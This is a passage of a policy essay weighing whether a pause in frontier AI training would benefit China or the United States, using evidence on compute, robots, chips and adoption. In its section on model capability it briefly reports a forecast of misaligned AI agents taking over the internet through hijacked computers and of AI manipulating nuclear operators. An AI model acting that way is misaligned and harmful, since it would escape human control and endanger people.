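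Electricity is another cost that could favour China. It can account for up to 40% of a data centre's operating costs, according to JPMorganChase. In late 2025 the average price was 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour in China and 18 in the United States. But these averages exaggerate the difference for data centres. Those around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou pay 7 to 9 cents, while those around Dallas pay 6 to 8.

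### Who benefits from an open model

Because anyone can download an open-weight model, publishing one does not give its home country an exclusive advantage. Airbnb's head, Brian Chesky, has said that the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a Chinese model. When an American company uses such a model to answer its customers more cheaply, most of the productivity gain goes to the United States. Wu (2026), in *Are the US’ AI models better than China’s?*, compares Chinese AI with solar panels, batteries and electric cars, where China cut costs and accepted thin margins until it had a mass market. He says the comparison fails because those industries stayed in China, so Chinese firms kept learning from them. An open-weight model can run on someone else's chips and be adapted with someone else's data, so much of the learning goes to whoever adapts it.

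China could still gain more at home if its own firms use these models more intensively. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky et al., 2026) provides some evidence of this among software developers. Chinese and American developers adopted open models at similar rates just after release, but use kept growing in China after it levelled off in the United States. American patents hardly ever mention Chinese models, but Jin and colleagues suspect that legal caution hides some of the real use, since researchers at American companies do write about Chinese models in their papers. These measures all concern people who build software or do research, a small and unusual part of either economy.

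Jin and colleagues compared official releases of open models with versions that outside developers had fine-tuned from them. In every size class, the best fine-tuned versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests, and the advantage was largest for small models. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow most fine-tuning of this kind, so small open models could keep getting better at particular jobs during a pause, in China and everywhere else.

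During a pause, users would still have the models that Chinese companies have already published, because nobody can withdraw them. But those companies might not publish many new ones. JPMorganChase reports that some Chinese firms have begun to keep their more advanced models private because open releases earn them too little.

### Robots in Chinese and American factories

The case for China looks strongest in manufacturing, where good statistics are available. China accounted for 59% of the world's new robot installations in 2025 and installed about nine times as many robots as the United States, according to the latest figures in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in September 2026. The most recent figures for robots already in use in the two countries are from 2024. IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million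 Factory Robots* (2025) gives the Chinese total, and the American total can be calculated from the US share of the world's robots, which was 8.4% according to IFR's *World Robotics 2025* (2025).

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | 354,000 | Almost 38,500 |
| Change from 2024 | +20% | +12% |
| Robots in use, 2024 | 2,027,000 | About 392,000 |
| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2024 | 166 | 307 |

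The last row favors the United States, which has almost twice as many robots per manufacturing worker as China. Until recently most people believed the opposite, because IFR had put the Chinese figure at 470, ahead of Germany and Japan, as Yicai Global's *China's Industrial Robot Installations Rose 5% Last Year Amid Global Decline* reported. IFR then adopted updated employment data from China's statistics bureau. Its *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* gives a new figure of 166, which ranks China 22nd in the world and the United States eighth.

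Klaassen and McDonald, writing before this revision, say that China has overtaken Germany and Japan in robot density, but their own figures cast doubt on that. They put China's manufacturing workforce at about 105 million. Two million robots among that many workers is about 193 per 10,000, compared with 449 in Germany and 446 in Japan.

The total number of robots shows how much experience China has in building, installing and maintaining them, and how large a market its suppliers can count on. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of the robots installed in China in 2025. Density shows how far automation has reached into the typical factory, which is closer to what Ding means by diffusion. China is behind the United States in density but catching up. Its density grew by 17% in 2024, compared with 4% for North America. If China kept up that rate and the United States grew at the North American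 rate, the two would be level around 2030.

China's new robots are also less concentrated in one industry than America's, which in Ding's theory is a good sign. China Daily's *Chinese factories embrace robot-driven production* (2026) reports that in 2025 China's electronics industry installed 96,400 robots, its car industry 78,900, and metal and machinery 78,700. In the United States, according to preliminary figures from IFR, carmakers installed 13,500 of about 38,000, while food, metal and machinery, and electronics installed roughly 3,000 each. Installations in China's weaker industries are erratic, though. In food and drink, they fell by 37% in 2025 after rising by 86% the year before. Either a subsidy campaign or a few large plants finishing their orders could cause such a swing.

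### How much of this is AI

Most industrial robots don't need a frontier model, and many use little AI of any kind. A conventional welding robot repeats movements an engineer programmed. China's stock of robots doubled in the three years to 2024, so about a million of them were already working in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Klaassen and McDonald count these robots as evidence of AI adoption, which mixes an older wave of automation with the current one.

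MIIT's plan describes how factories use AI. Image-recognition software checks for defects, and other programs predict machine breakdowns or schedule production. These systems have to respond quickly and reliably, and a small model trained on the factory's data is often enough. So the ministries ask for small models for niche industrial settings and lightweight ones that are easy to deploy. They see a role for large models in design, programming, sales forecasting and order management, which are office work even at a manufacturer.

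China's factory automation depends so little on frontier models that it would continue almost as fast during a pause as without one. A pause would therefore help China here only by holding back American advances that might otherwise outweigh its lead in manufacturing, such as a model that made robots much easier to programme or office workers far more productive.

Humanoid robots are a partial exception. According to Chan, the carmakers Xiaomi and NIO are experimenting with them on assembly lines, and the robot maker Unitree said it had built more than 5,000 in 2025, far fewer than the 354,000 conventional robots installed in China that year. MIIT wants model production lines that use humanoids, and local governments have helped set up laboratories where human operators generate training data for robots.

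To be useful in many jobs, a humanoid needs a general model that can interpret what the robot sees and decide how it should move. Chan names the American developers Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind among the leaders in such models, and thinks China's advantage lies in making the machines cheaply and in large numbers. If today's robot models are not yet good enough, a strict halt could leave China able to build millions of humanoids but without the software to make them worth buying. The limits that Scher and colleagues propose would probably allow developers to train some specialised robot models, but not very large ones.

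### Which kind of pause would suit China

China's gain would depend as much on the terms of an agreement as on its skill in using AI. JPMorganChase reports that DeepSeek puts its V4 model, released in April 2026, roughly three to six months behind the best American models. While both countries keep training, a Chinese company that waits half a year will therefore get about the capability that its American competitor has now. Under a strict halt, it would have to wait until the treaty ended. Relying on "good enough" models would then be riskier than it is while better ones keep arriving.

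A cap on capability would remove this problem, because Chinese companies could reach the cap too, and the two countries would then compete on how they use roughly equal models. The argument that China would gain fits this proposal better than any other made so far, provided that Chinese companies have enough compute to reach the cap.

The halt drafted by Scher and colleagues would benefit China in a different way, by making American chips easier to buy. That would relieve the compute shortage that now limits how widely Chinese firms can run their models. China would gain least from pacing on Amodei's terms, which offers neither benefit.

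## The case that the United States would gain

Ding thinks adopting technology matters more than inventing it, but he doesn't expect China to win a contest over adoption. He thinks China is much worse at spreading technology than its patents and top laboratories suggest. On his account, a pause would shift the competition towards adoption, which the United States does better. American companies also have far more compute than Chinese ones, and a pause would free part of it for running models.

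### China's diffusion deficit

*The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding 2024) argues that China has a diffusion deficit. Ding gave the main numbers to the US Senate's intelligence committee in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding 2023). He pointed out that the committee's 2022 report on protecting American innovation used "innovation" or "crown jewels" more than ten times and never mentioned "diffusion" or "adoption".

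Ding's numbers come from the Global Innovation Index, in which the World Intellectual Property Organization ranks countries on many indicators. He sorted these indicators into two groups. The first, innovation capacity, includes measures such as the quality of a country's three best universities and the research spending of the three companies that spend the most on it. He used the second, diffusion capacity, for measures associated with the spread of new methods, such as how closely businesses and universities work together. He then averaged each country's world rankings within each group.

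| Average world rank, 2020 index | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion capacity | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| Places lost between the two | 33.4 | 15.0 |

China ranks within two places of the United States on innovation but about 20 places behind it on diffusion. Both countries rank higher on innovation than on diffusion, but the difference between the two rankings is more than twice as large for China.

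An average of ranks is a rough measure. It depends on how Ding grouped the indicators, and a gap of ten places can reflect a large difference in practice or a tiny one. It should also be fairly easy for a country of 1.4 billion people to produce three excellent universities. This partly supports Ding's complaint that the usual measures cover a country's best few institutions and miss the typical ones.

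He argues that measures of innovation can mislead, as they did after the Second World War, when they made the Soviet Union's prospects look better than they were. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), he likens China today to the Soviet Union of the 1960s. He contrasts both with the United States of the late nineteenth century, which was stronger in adoption than in science. He also cites a study by the economist Michelle Alexopoulos, in which measures of how actively people spread information about new products and processes tracked later changes in productivity better than research spending and patenting did.

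The Soviet comparison is the weaker of the two. Central planning held back Soviet adoption because factory managers often had no reason to copy a better method. Chinese manufacturers compete hard with one another and sell worldwide, so they do have a reason.

### Which indicators have aged

Most of Ding's evidence predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. China's rank of 83rd in the International Telecommunication Union's index of digital access and use, 67 places behind the United States, dates from 2017. His cloud computing figures are from 2018, when American firms had an average adoption rate above 85%, more than double the Chinese rate. Using data from 2020 and 2021, he counted 159 American universities and 29 Chinese ones with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference.

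Newer figures partly support Ding and partly contradict him. He listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt. China's huge lead in new installations counts against him, but its lower number of robots per worker supports him. Generative AI has also spread among Chinese users far faster than would be expected in a country with a serious diffusion problem, though using a chatbot takes much less effort than reorganising a firm. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) cites a survey that found wider use among Chinese enterprises but slightly deeper use among American ones.

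Ding told the senators that Chinese language models were "years, not months" behind, but the gap is now a matter of months. His judgement was about invention, so the narrower gap doesn't refute his claim about adoption. But he also described an "implementation gap", meaning that language models cost too much for small and medium-sized Chinese businesses to use. Free Chinese models have since removed part of that cost.

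The deficit probably still exists in business software and in the typical factory, though it is probably smaller than it was in 2020. It is a reason to doubt that China would easily win a contest over adoption, but the evidence for it is too old to show on its own that the United States would win.

### Counting the two countries' compute

Ding told the senators that measures of innovation may be the right ones for some questions, including control over supply chains. AI chips are such a case, because a country's firms can't use more AI than the available chips can run, however good the country is at adopting it.

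Estimates differ on which country has more compute. Qian and Liu report that a white paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, gives China about 39% of the world's "intelligent computing capacity" and the United States 31%. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes the American advantage in total compute as ten times as many "AI workers". Epoch AI, a research group, compared single sites in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) and found that one of China's largest AI data centres has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

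Other estimates fall between these figures or well beyond them. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counted chips, while the AI Futures Project compared total compute. Somala and Bye's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) compared new production, as did an Institute for Progress estimate cited by the Hudson Institute.

| Estimate | What it counts | American figure as a multiple of the Chinese |
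|---|---|---|
| White paper cited by Qian and Liu | "Intelligent computing capacity" | 0.8 |
| CSIS | AI chips at the end of 2025, whatever their power | 3 |
| AI Futures Project | Total compute, in an older estimate | 5 |
| RAND | Total compute, expressed as "AI workers" | 10 |
| Cottier and Bye | Colossus 2 against Huawei's Horinger site | 14 |
| Somala and Bye | Nvidia's output of compute against Huawei's | 25 |
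| Hudson Institute | All American output in 2026 against Huawei's | 43 to 111 |

Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates count different things. CSIS projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China, counting weak and strong chips equally. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B200 is about 3.3 times as powerful as Huawei's Ascend 910C. If every American chip outperformed every Chinese one by that much, the threefold lead in chips would become a tenfold lead in compute, which is RAND's figure. But many of China's chips are made by Nvidia, and many American ones are older than the B200, so the true compute ratio is more likely to be between three and ten.

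The Chinese white paper is harder to reconcile with the other figures. Even a plain count of chips gives the United States three times as many as China, so the academy must include hardware that CSIS leaves out or assume that far more Chinese machines are in service. Qian and Liu repeat the shares without a definition or a year. They also report that the United States has 5,381 data centres to China's 449. That comparison points in the opposite direction but is no more useful, because a data centre can be one floor of an office block or a campus the size of a town.

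Another common figure has the opposite bias because it classifies chips by the company that designed them, so an Nvidia chip in Shanghai counts as American. American firms accounted for 96% of the world's AI compute in late 2025 by this measure, according to the American Action Forum, which cites Stanford's AI Index.

### What satellites show at Horinger

For Epoch AI's comparison, Cottier and Bye bought satellite images of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and counted the cooling units on the roofs. The type and size of the units show how much heat they can remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside can draw. Four buildings had cooling dense enough for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Moving fans and what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower suggested that three of the four were running. The fourth should open by December.

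They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips the company would have installed, assuming four months between sale and use. The three working buildings probably hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these have about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000. Colossus 2 could therefore be 8 to 31 times as large.

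The size of a country's largest site matters most for training, which needs many closely connected chips. Inference can run at hundreds of smaller sites, so the Horinger comparison is a better guide to how large a model China could train than to how many people it could serve.

By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips and 600,000 of the weaker 910B. Each 910C has about 0.76 times the compute of an H100, so the 910Cs together equal roughly 690,000 H100s, or about 60% of the compute in Colossus 2 alone.

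Huawei's newer chips will not close the gap soon. The best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects the gap to grow to seventeen times by 2027. Somala and Bye think Huawei will improve a great deal by 2030 but still not catch Nvidia, because export controls restrict what it most needs to expand.

### Borrowed chips and the November rule

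Chinese companies make up much of the shortfall with American chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 needs very roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. They will have remote access to the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a *South China Morning Post* report that ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) summarises. These figures are rough, but smuggling and renting each seem to supply more compute than all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March.

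That forecast came out in October, before a new US rule took effect on 19 November. The rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Renting had been a gap in the controls for years. Ding noted in 2023 that Chinese researchers could legally rent the best American chips from Amazon or Microsoft. If officials enforce the rule well, the 2.8 million will not materialise. The number of smuggled chips is a reason to doubt that they will, though a large data centre abroad is harder to hide than a crate of chips.

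During a pause, chip controls would mainly limit how much Chinese firms could use the models they already had, though much of the debate over the controls concerns whether China can build frontier models. A bank in Chengdu that wanted an AI agent for every clerk might find that its cloud provider lacked the chips to run them. The Hudson Institute notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek already speak publicly about compute shortages.

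However, Washington might not keep the controls. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group expects a policy somewhere between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement. A mutual pause would be a bargain with China, and Beijing would have good reason to ask for chips in return. Even firm controls may lose their effect if the pause is long. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that export controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership.

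### Moving compute from training to inference

The most original part of the American case is that a pause would free compute for inference. In an invented example, Country A has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for research and training, which leaves 40 for inference. Country B has 15 units and uses 6 for research and training, which leaves 9. If a pause moves all compute to inference, the ratio of A's inference compute to B's grows by half. The lower rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

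| Invented case | A's inference | B's inference | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pause | 40 | 9 | 4.4 times |
| All compute moves to inference | 100 | 15 | 6.7 times |
| A keeps 40 units in research, B keeps none | 60 | 15 | 4.0 times |
| A's customers want only 60 units | 60 | 15 | 4.0 times |
| B buys 15 more units | 100 | 30 | 3.3 times |

The size of A's lead in compute has no effect on the growth in its advantage. If *r* is the share of compute that a country spends on research and training, moving everything to inference multiplies A's advantage by

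(1 − *r*_B) / (1 − *r*_A),

which here is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A gains ground only if it had been spending the larger share on research. If both countries spent 60%, the ratio would stay where it was, and if B spent more, it would fall.

American companies probably do devote a large share to research. Lifland and colleagues suggest a 70% minimum for outside customers, which would be an odd rule if companies already met it. But a Chinese laboratory short of chips and trying to keep up might devote as large a share, or a larger one. The argument depends on this comparison, which the estimates of national totals don't settle.

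The effect would be smaller if some research continued. Scher and colleagues would allow research on safety and particular applications, and American companies might keep a larger share of their compute for it because they have more researchers. In the example, if B moves all its compute to inference but A keeps more than a third of its total compute in research, A's advantage ends up smaller than it was at the start.

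There might also be no buyers for the extra capacity. An American insurer that has not yet worked out how to use AI agents will not run two and a half times as many just because chips have become available. Lower prices would attract some use, but in Ding's theory the shortage is of people who can fit the technology to the work. Extra compute should be worth more in China, where companies are rationing it. In the example, B gains only 6 units but could use them to serve customers it had been turning away, while much of A's 60 might go to uses that barely cover the cost of their electricity.

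The result would also depend on the design of the pause. A strict halt would free the most American compute, but the version Scher and colleagues drafted would also ease chip sales to China. Amodei's version of pacing would keep the chip controls but free little compute. The United States would gain most from a halt that left the export controls in place, and China would have the least reason to sign that agreement.

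A pause would also weaken one way for China to catch up. The AI Futures Project points out that American compute is split among many companies, so China could catch up in training by concentrating its smaller stock in a single project. Concentration would lose most of its value in a pause, because inference does not need to happen in one place and a dozen American companies could each serve their own customers.

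### Would cheap models make the chips unnecessary?

One reply is that Chinese developers have learned to build competitive models with less compute. DeepSeek produced a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 with a fraction of the compute. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* says this success encouraged people to argue that chip controls rest on a false assumption, because a country might not need large amounts of the best hardware to compete.

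OpenAI's engineers found that o1 did better when it had more time, and therefore more compute, to work on a problem after training. Cheap computation is therefore a reason to let such models work longer. A company that might once have used a model to answer a single question can now leave an agent running for hours, which creates many times more demand for chips.

American firms can also download efficient Chinese models. If such a model halved the compute needed for each answer, A's 100 units in the invented example would do the work of 200 and B's 15 would do the work of 30, so the ratio would not change.

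Cheap models would help China if demand for AI were limited. Suppose countries A and B each had only 30 units' worth of useful work for their models. B could now do all of its work, and A's remaining capacity would earn nothing. Demand probably is limited for translating documents and answering routine questions, because a firm has only so many of each. A limit seems much less likely in software development or scientific research, where people can usually think of more to try. America's advantage in compute would therefore matter most in the most demanding uses, and very little in much of ordinary office work.

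Comparing chips by raw computing power also leaves out memory, which affects how fast they run models. According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 but runs models faster because it has more and better memory. A country could somewhat narrow the gap in AI use by improving memory, without matching Nvidia's processors.

### Electricity

China has a clear advantage in electric power. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025) reports that China has added an average of about 50 gigawatts of generating capacity a year since 2010, compared with about 1 gigawatt in the United States. China built a 1,287-mile transmission line from Sichuan to the east coast in less than three years, while a 732-mile American line, meant to carry wind power from Wyoming, took more than 15 years to get from proposal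 to groundbreaking.

Kalra and colleagues also report that China's power supply has been less reliable and that the country wastes a good deal of wind and solar power because its grid can't carry it all. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, still think the power build-out could help China narrow the gap in AI.

China can't turn its electricity advantage into AI computing without chips. In an average year, it adds about 175 times the power capacity of the four AI buildings at Horinger. Even if half of that came from wind and solar farms that often stand idle, China would have far more electricity than its AI chips could use. Huawei's chips also do less work per watt than Nvidia's, which offsets part of the advantage.

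Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, but grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly restrict new ones. A pause in frontier training would partly ease these limits, because companies could run customers' work in data centres that already have power and were used for training.

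Most of the American gain would come early in a pause, because companies can reassign existing chips in weeks or months. After that, each country could expand its computing only by adding chips and the power to run them. If the agreement also stopped research on more efficient chips, as Scher and colleagues propose, every increase in computing would need a roughly proportional increase in electricity. China would then benefit from its power stations, if it could make or buy enough of the older chips. On this count, a two-year pause looks better for the United States than a fifteen-year one.

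### Models, business software and allied markets

American firms would enter a pause with better models, and Brookings sees a clear American lead in long tasks that models do on their own. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that the United States could slow down without losing its lead, as long as it made sure China held back too.

That lead looks small on test scores. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* put it at 2.7% in 2026. Access may matter more than the scores. An American company can buy the best American model or download a Chinese one. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so Chinese companies have fewer models to choose from, and a halt in frontier training would preserve that disadvantage.

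American businesses also have more of the software that makes AI easy to add. A firm that already keeps its orders, customers and accounts in cloud software can often switch on an assistant from the same supplier, while a firm that keeps these records on paper or on unconnected office computers has to digitise them first. Qian and Liu put the American share of the world market for AI software and services at roughly 60%. These advantages do not depend on training new models, so they would survive any of the proposed agreements.

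But an established system can also hold a country back. Ding mentions the "advantages of backwardness", which sometimes let latecomers adopt a technology faster than its pioneers, and he counts mobile payments among China's successes. A Chinese firm with no old software in place might build its work around AI agents from the start. Still, mobile payments mostly required shoppers to change one habit, and changing most business processes is much more complicated.

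American suppliers would also have richer markets abroad. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"*, calls the United States the world's supplier of advanced compute and wants it to export chips to everyone except China. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, describes a possible 2028 in which democracies lead in model intelligence, adoption and worldwide distribution. A halt would freeze their lead in intelligence but leave American companies free to sell existing models to allied governments, hospitals and banks. The revenue could pay for more data centres, and customers that built their systems around American software would find it costly to switch.

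These sales could also help China. A data centre full of American chips can run any model, including a Chinese one that is free to download. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) warns that American infrastructure is already helping Chinese models spread. American chipmakers and cloud companies would still get paid. But if customers in allied countries decided that a free Chinese model was good enough, American AI developers would lose much of the market they are expected to gain under this argument.

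## The case that model capability would still decide

The argument that China would gain from a pause and the argument that the US would gain both assume that the contest would shift to adoption. Some people who build frontier models would dispute that, because they think the quality of a country's best models matters more than how widely the country uses them. If they are right, a pause would mostly freeze the balance of power as it stood when training stopped.

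Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay imagining two outcomes of US–China competition, gives the clearest ranking of the fronts on which the two countries compete. The four fronts are intelligence (who develops the most capable models), domestic adoption, global distribution, and resilience (who stays politically stable as AI changes the economy). Anthropic puts intelligence first, which suits its business of selling frontier models. It expects new capabilities to cause the largest geopolitical changes, and it argues that better models also win more customers.

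Many American policymakers and think tanks hold a cruder version of this view. They treat the rivalry as zero-sum and assume that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line and expects a continuing contest for advantage. It was writing about open competition, and its chief executive opposes a pause, so applying its ranking to a pause is an inference.

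### A few users may be enough

Ding's theory concerns productivity, which rises only after thousands of firms change how they work. But a government that wants to design weapons or break into networks may need only a few laboratories and agencies to use a model well.

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, uses a computer as a remote employee would, and works alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

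In an essay from June, Amodei imagines 100 million of these geniuses and assigns 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacturing, weapons research, intelligence and general science. He thinks a country three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He therefore compares AI to nuclear weapons and rejects the view that countries should compete mainly by spreading their technology abroad.

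Amodei is not sure that nuclear deterrence would stop a country from using such an advantage. Powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. Surveillance and propaganda might also let one country take over another without any single moment that called for a nuclear response. He accepts that these things may prove impossible but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that. He also thinks defending against AI-built drones or cyberattacks will require comparably powerful AI.

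The best evidence that a few users can achieve a lot comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack. Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. One organisation achieved this with one model, but it was defending its own software. Ding responded to Anthropic in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. He points out that many of the systems tested turned out to be fairly well protected, and he doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

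A halt now might come before the most dangerous models are built. In September Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast assumes that capability keeps growing.

The halt would also keep the gap between the two countries near its present size. The best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, while the swordsmen in Amodei's comparison are three years behind. But when progress is fast, a few months can include an important jump in capability. If all training had stopped just after Anthropic finished Mythos Preview, the United States could have had a model that capable, and China might not have had one until the agreement ended.

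An American advantage in hacking would probably shrink during a long pause. A model that no longer improves will eventually find most of the flaws it can find in an existing program. Once developers fix those flaws in shared software such as Firefox, every user benefits, including those in China. The advantage would last longer against software that only Chinese organisations use, because its developers could not check it with the best American models.

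### AI that helps to build better AI

The second argument is that a lead in AI compounds. Amodei reported in January that AI was writing much of the code at Anthropic, and thought models might be only a year or two from building their successors on their own. He fears a "runaway advantage", in which the leader uses each generation to design the next and becomes hard to catch. By September he was attributing a sharp acceleration across the industry mainly to this process. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research.

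A simple model shows what would and would not compound. Let *x* be the level of a laboratory's best model, and suppose that research speeds up as *x* rises:

d*x*/d*t* = *b* + *ax*,

where *b* is the speed of research without AI's help and *a* measures how much AI adds. If two laboratories follow this rule and one starts ahead by *G*₀, the gap after *t* years is

*G*(*t*) = *G*₀ e^(*at*).

With *a* at about 0.69, the capability gap doubles every year and is eight times as large after three years. But the second laboratory still reaches each level the same number of months after the first, because both follow the same path.

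The delay itself will grow only if the leader has some other advantage, most likely compute. Anthropic argues that more compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and those algorithms make better use of the compute. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage in AI compute at nine to one and expects it to produce more and more research as AI researchers improve. He concludes that the United States could slow down without losing much of its lead, whereas Anthropic uses much the same reasoning to argue for tighter export controls.

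Ding has doubts about how smoothly AI will build AI. In ChinAI he describes an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and their main job became designing the agents' working environment and monitoring the results. He expects similar adjustments to take far longer across a whole economy or army. But he gives self-improving AI only one paragraph, and his example is ordinary software development rather than AI research. He also wrote before the acceleration that Amodei reported in September.

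A halt would largely defeat this argument, because the loop depends on training a successor. In the model above, *x* would stop rising and the gap would stay where it was. The main exception is research. Unless the agreement forbids it, laboratories could use their existing models to look for better training methods and save the results for when training resumes. The country with more compute and better models could then end the pause with a larger lead than its public models suggested. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would restrict such research. The emergency pause that Lifland and colleagues propose would leave no compute for it, because all compute would be reserved for outside customers.

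Existing models could also speed up research in other fields. Anthropic expects frontier models to shorten development cycles in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, and so to widen the leader's advantage in technologies that matter for national security. A pause in training need not stop most of this work, so a modest lead in models could still produce a growing lead in biology or materials, even if only a few hundred laboratories used the models. The gains would come more slowly than Anthropic expects, because the models would no longer improve.

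### Agents that need little installing

Supporters of this view can also argue that adoption depends on capability. Anthropic calls model capability a primary driver of adoption at home and of distribution abroad. It notes that businesses use Chinese open-weight models less than the best closed models, despite the attention the Chinese models receive. Price, trust and ease of purchase also influence what businesses choose, so this difference in use is weak evidence about the effect of capability alone.

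Older business software made firms reorganise their data and procedures to suit it. Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, might not, because an agent that can use a keyboard and mouse, read the company's documents and ask when an instruction is unclear could start work much as a new employee does. Amodei expects such AI to replace human labour in general instead of particular jobs. If it also replaced many of the engineers on whom adoption depends in Ding's theory, the country with the most capable agents would find adoption easiest.

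During a pause, agents would get easier to install only if the software around them improved. The argument would then depend on what the models could do when training stopped. If they could already be set up for most firms' work with little help, American firms would have an advantage that Chinese firms could not buy. If they still needed a lot of help, the supply of engineers would matter as much as Ding thinks, and there would be no better models to make up for a shortage.

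Anthropic concedes that adoption could outweigh a lead in models. It writes that China could overcome an "intelligence deficit" by putting near-frontier AI into its economy and security services faster and selling it cheaply abroad. In the less favourable of its two scenarios for 2028, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and faster adoption shifts the balance of power towards China. In the more favourable one, the American lead is 12 to 24 months and growing.

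This concession matters for a pause because the gap today is much closer to the few months in Anthropic's bad scenario than to the year or two in its good one. By Anthropic's reasoning, a pause now would preserve a lead too small to settle the contest, so adoption could decide it. Ding disputes that China would then win on adoption, and in ChinAI he repeats his evidence that Chinese businesses are slower to take up new technology.

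### Models that companies have not released

Public rankings compare the models that companies have released, but a halt would freeze the best models that exist. These can differ, as when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners but did not put it on general sale. *America First*, an openly speculative essay, argues that companies could publish new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal progress nearly as much.

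The difference affects estimates of the American lead. Suppose American companies keep a new model private for three months and Chinese companies for one. If the Chinese models come out four months after equivalent American ones, the Chinese developers actually finished them six months later:

4 + 3 − 1 = 6.

If Chinese companies held their models back for longer than American ones did, the true gap would be smaller than the gap between released models. These delays vary from model to model, and nobody outside the companies knows them well.

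Unreleased models matter most for uses that need few people. An intelligence agency could use one while ordinary firms used weaker models, so the two countries might look close in commercial AI but be further apart in cyber operations. Anthropic warns that the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to a model like Mythos Preview if a Chinese laboratory had built it. Ding grants in ChinAI that the warning has some validity, because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might apply. But he cites a study that found the rules unclear about who must report flaws and how serious a flaw must be to require a report.

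A pause would weaken this argument less than the argument about self-improving AI, because a ban on new training leaves finished models in place, including unreleased ones. Both countries would have a reason to finish their largest training runs before the ban took effect. Lifland and colleagues want their pause to cover internal models as well as public ones, which would stop companies from improving them in private. But it would not reveal to the other country how good those models already were. A rule that only delayed releases would be worse, because companies could keep improving their internal models.

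### Why China might refuse second place

If the best model decides the balance, a halt has an obvious drawback for China. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that to get a mutual deal, the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling", presumably by restricting China's access to what its AI developers need.

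China's objection would be weaker if Ding is right. A country that expected to gain by adopting AI widely could tolerate slightly worse models, especially if the agreement let it buy more chips. Beijing's position in any negotiation would be some evidence of which theory its leaders believe. But even a government that cared little about being second would have reason to complain in order to win concessions.

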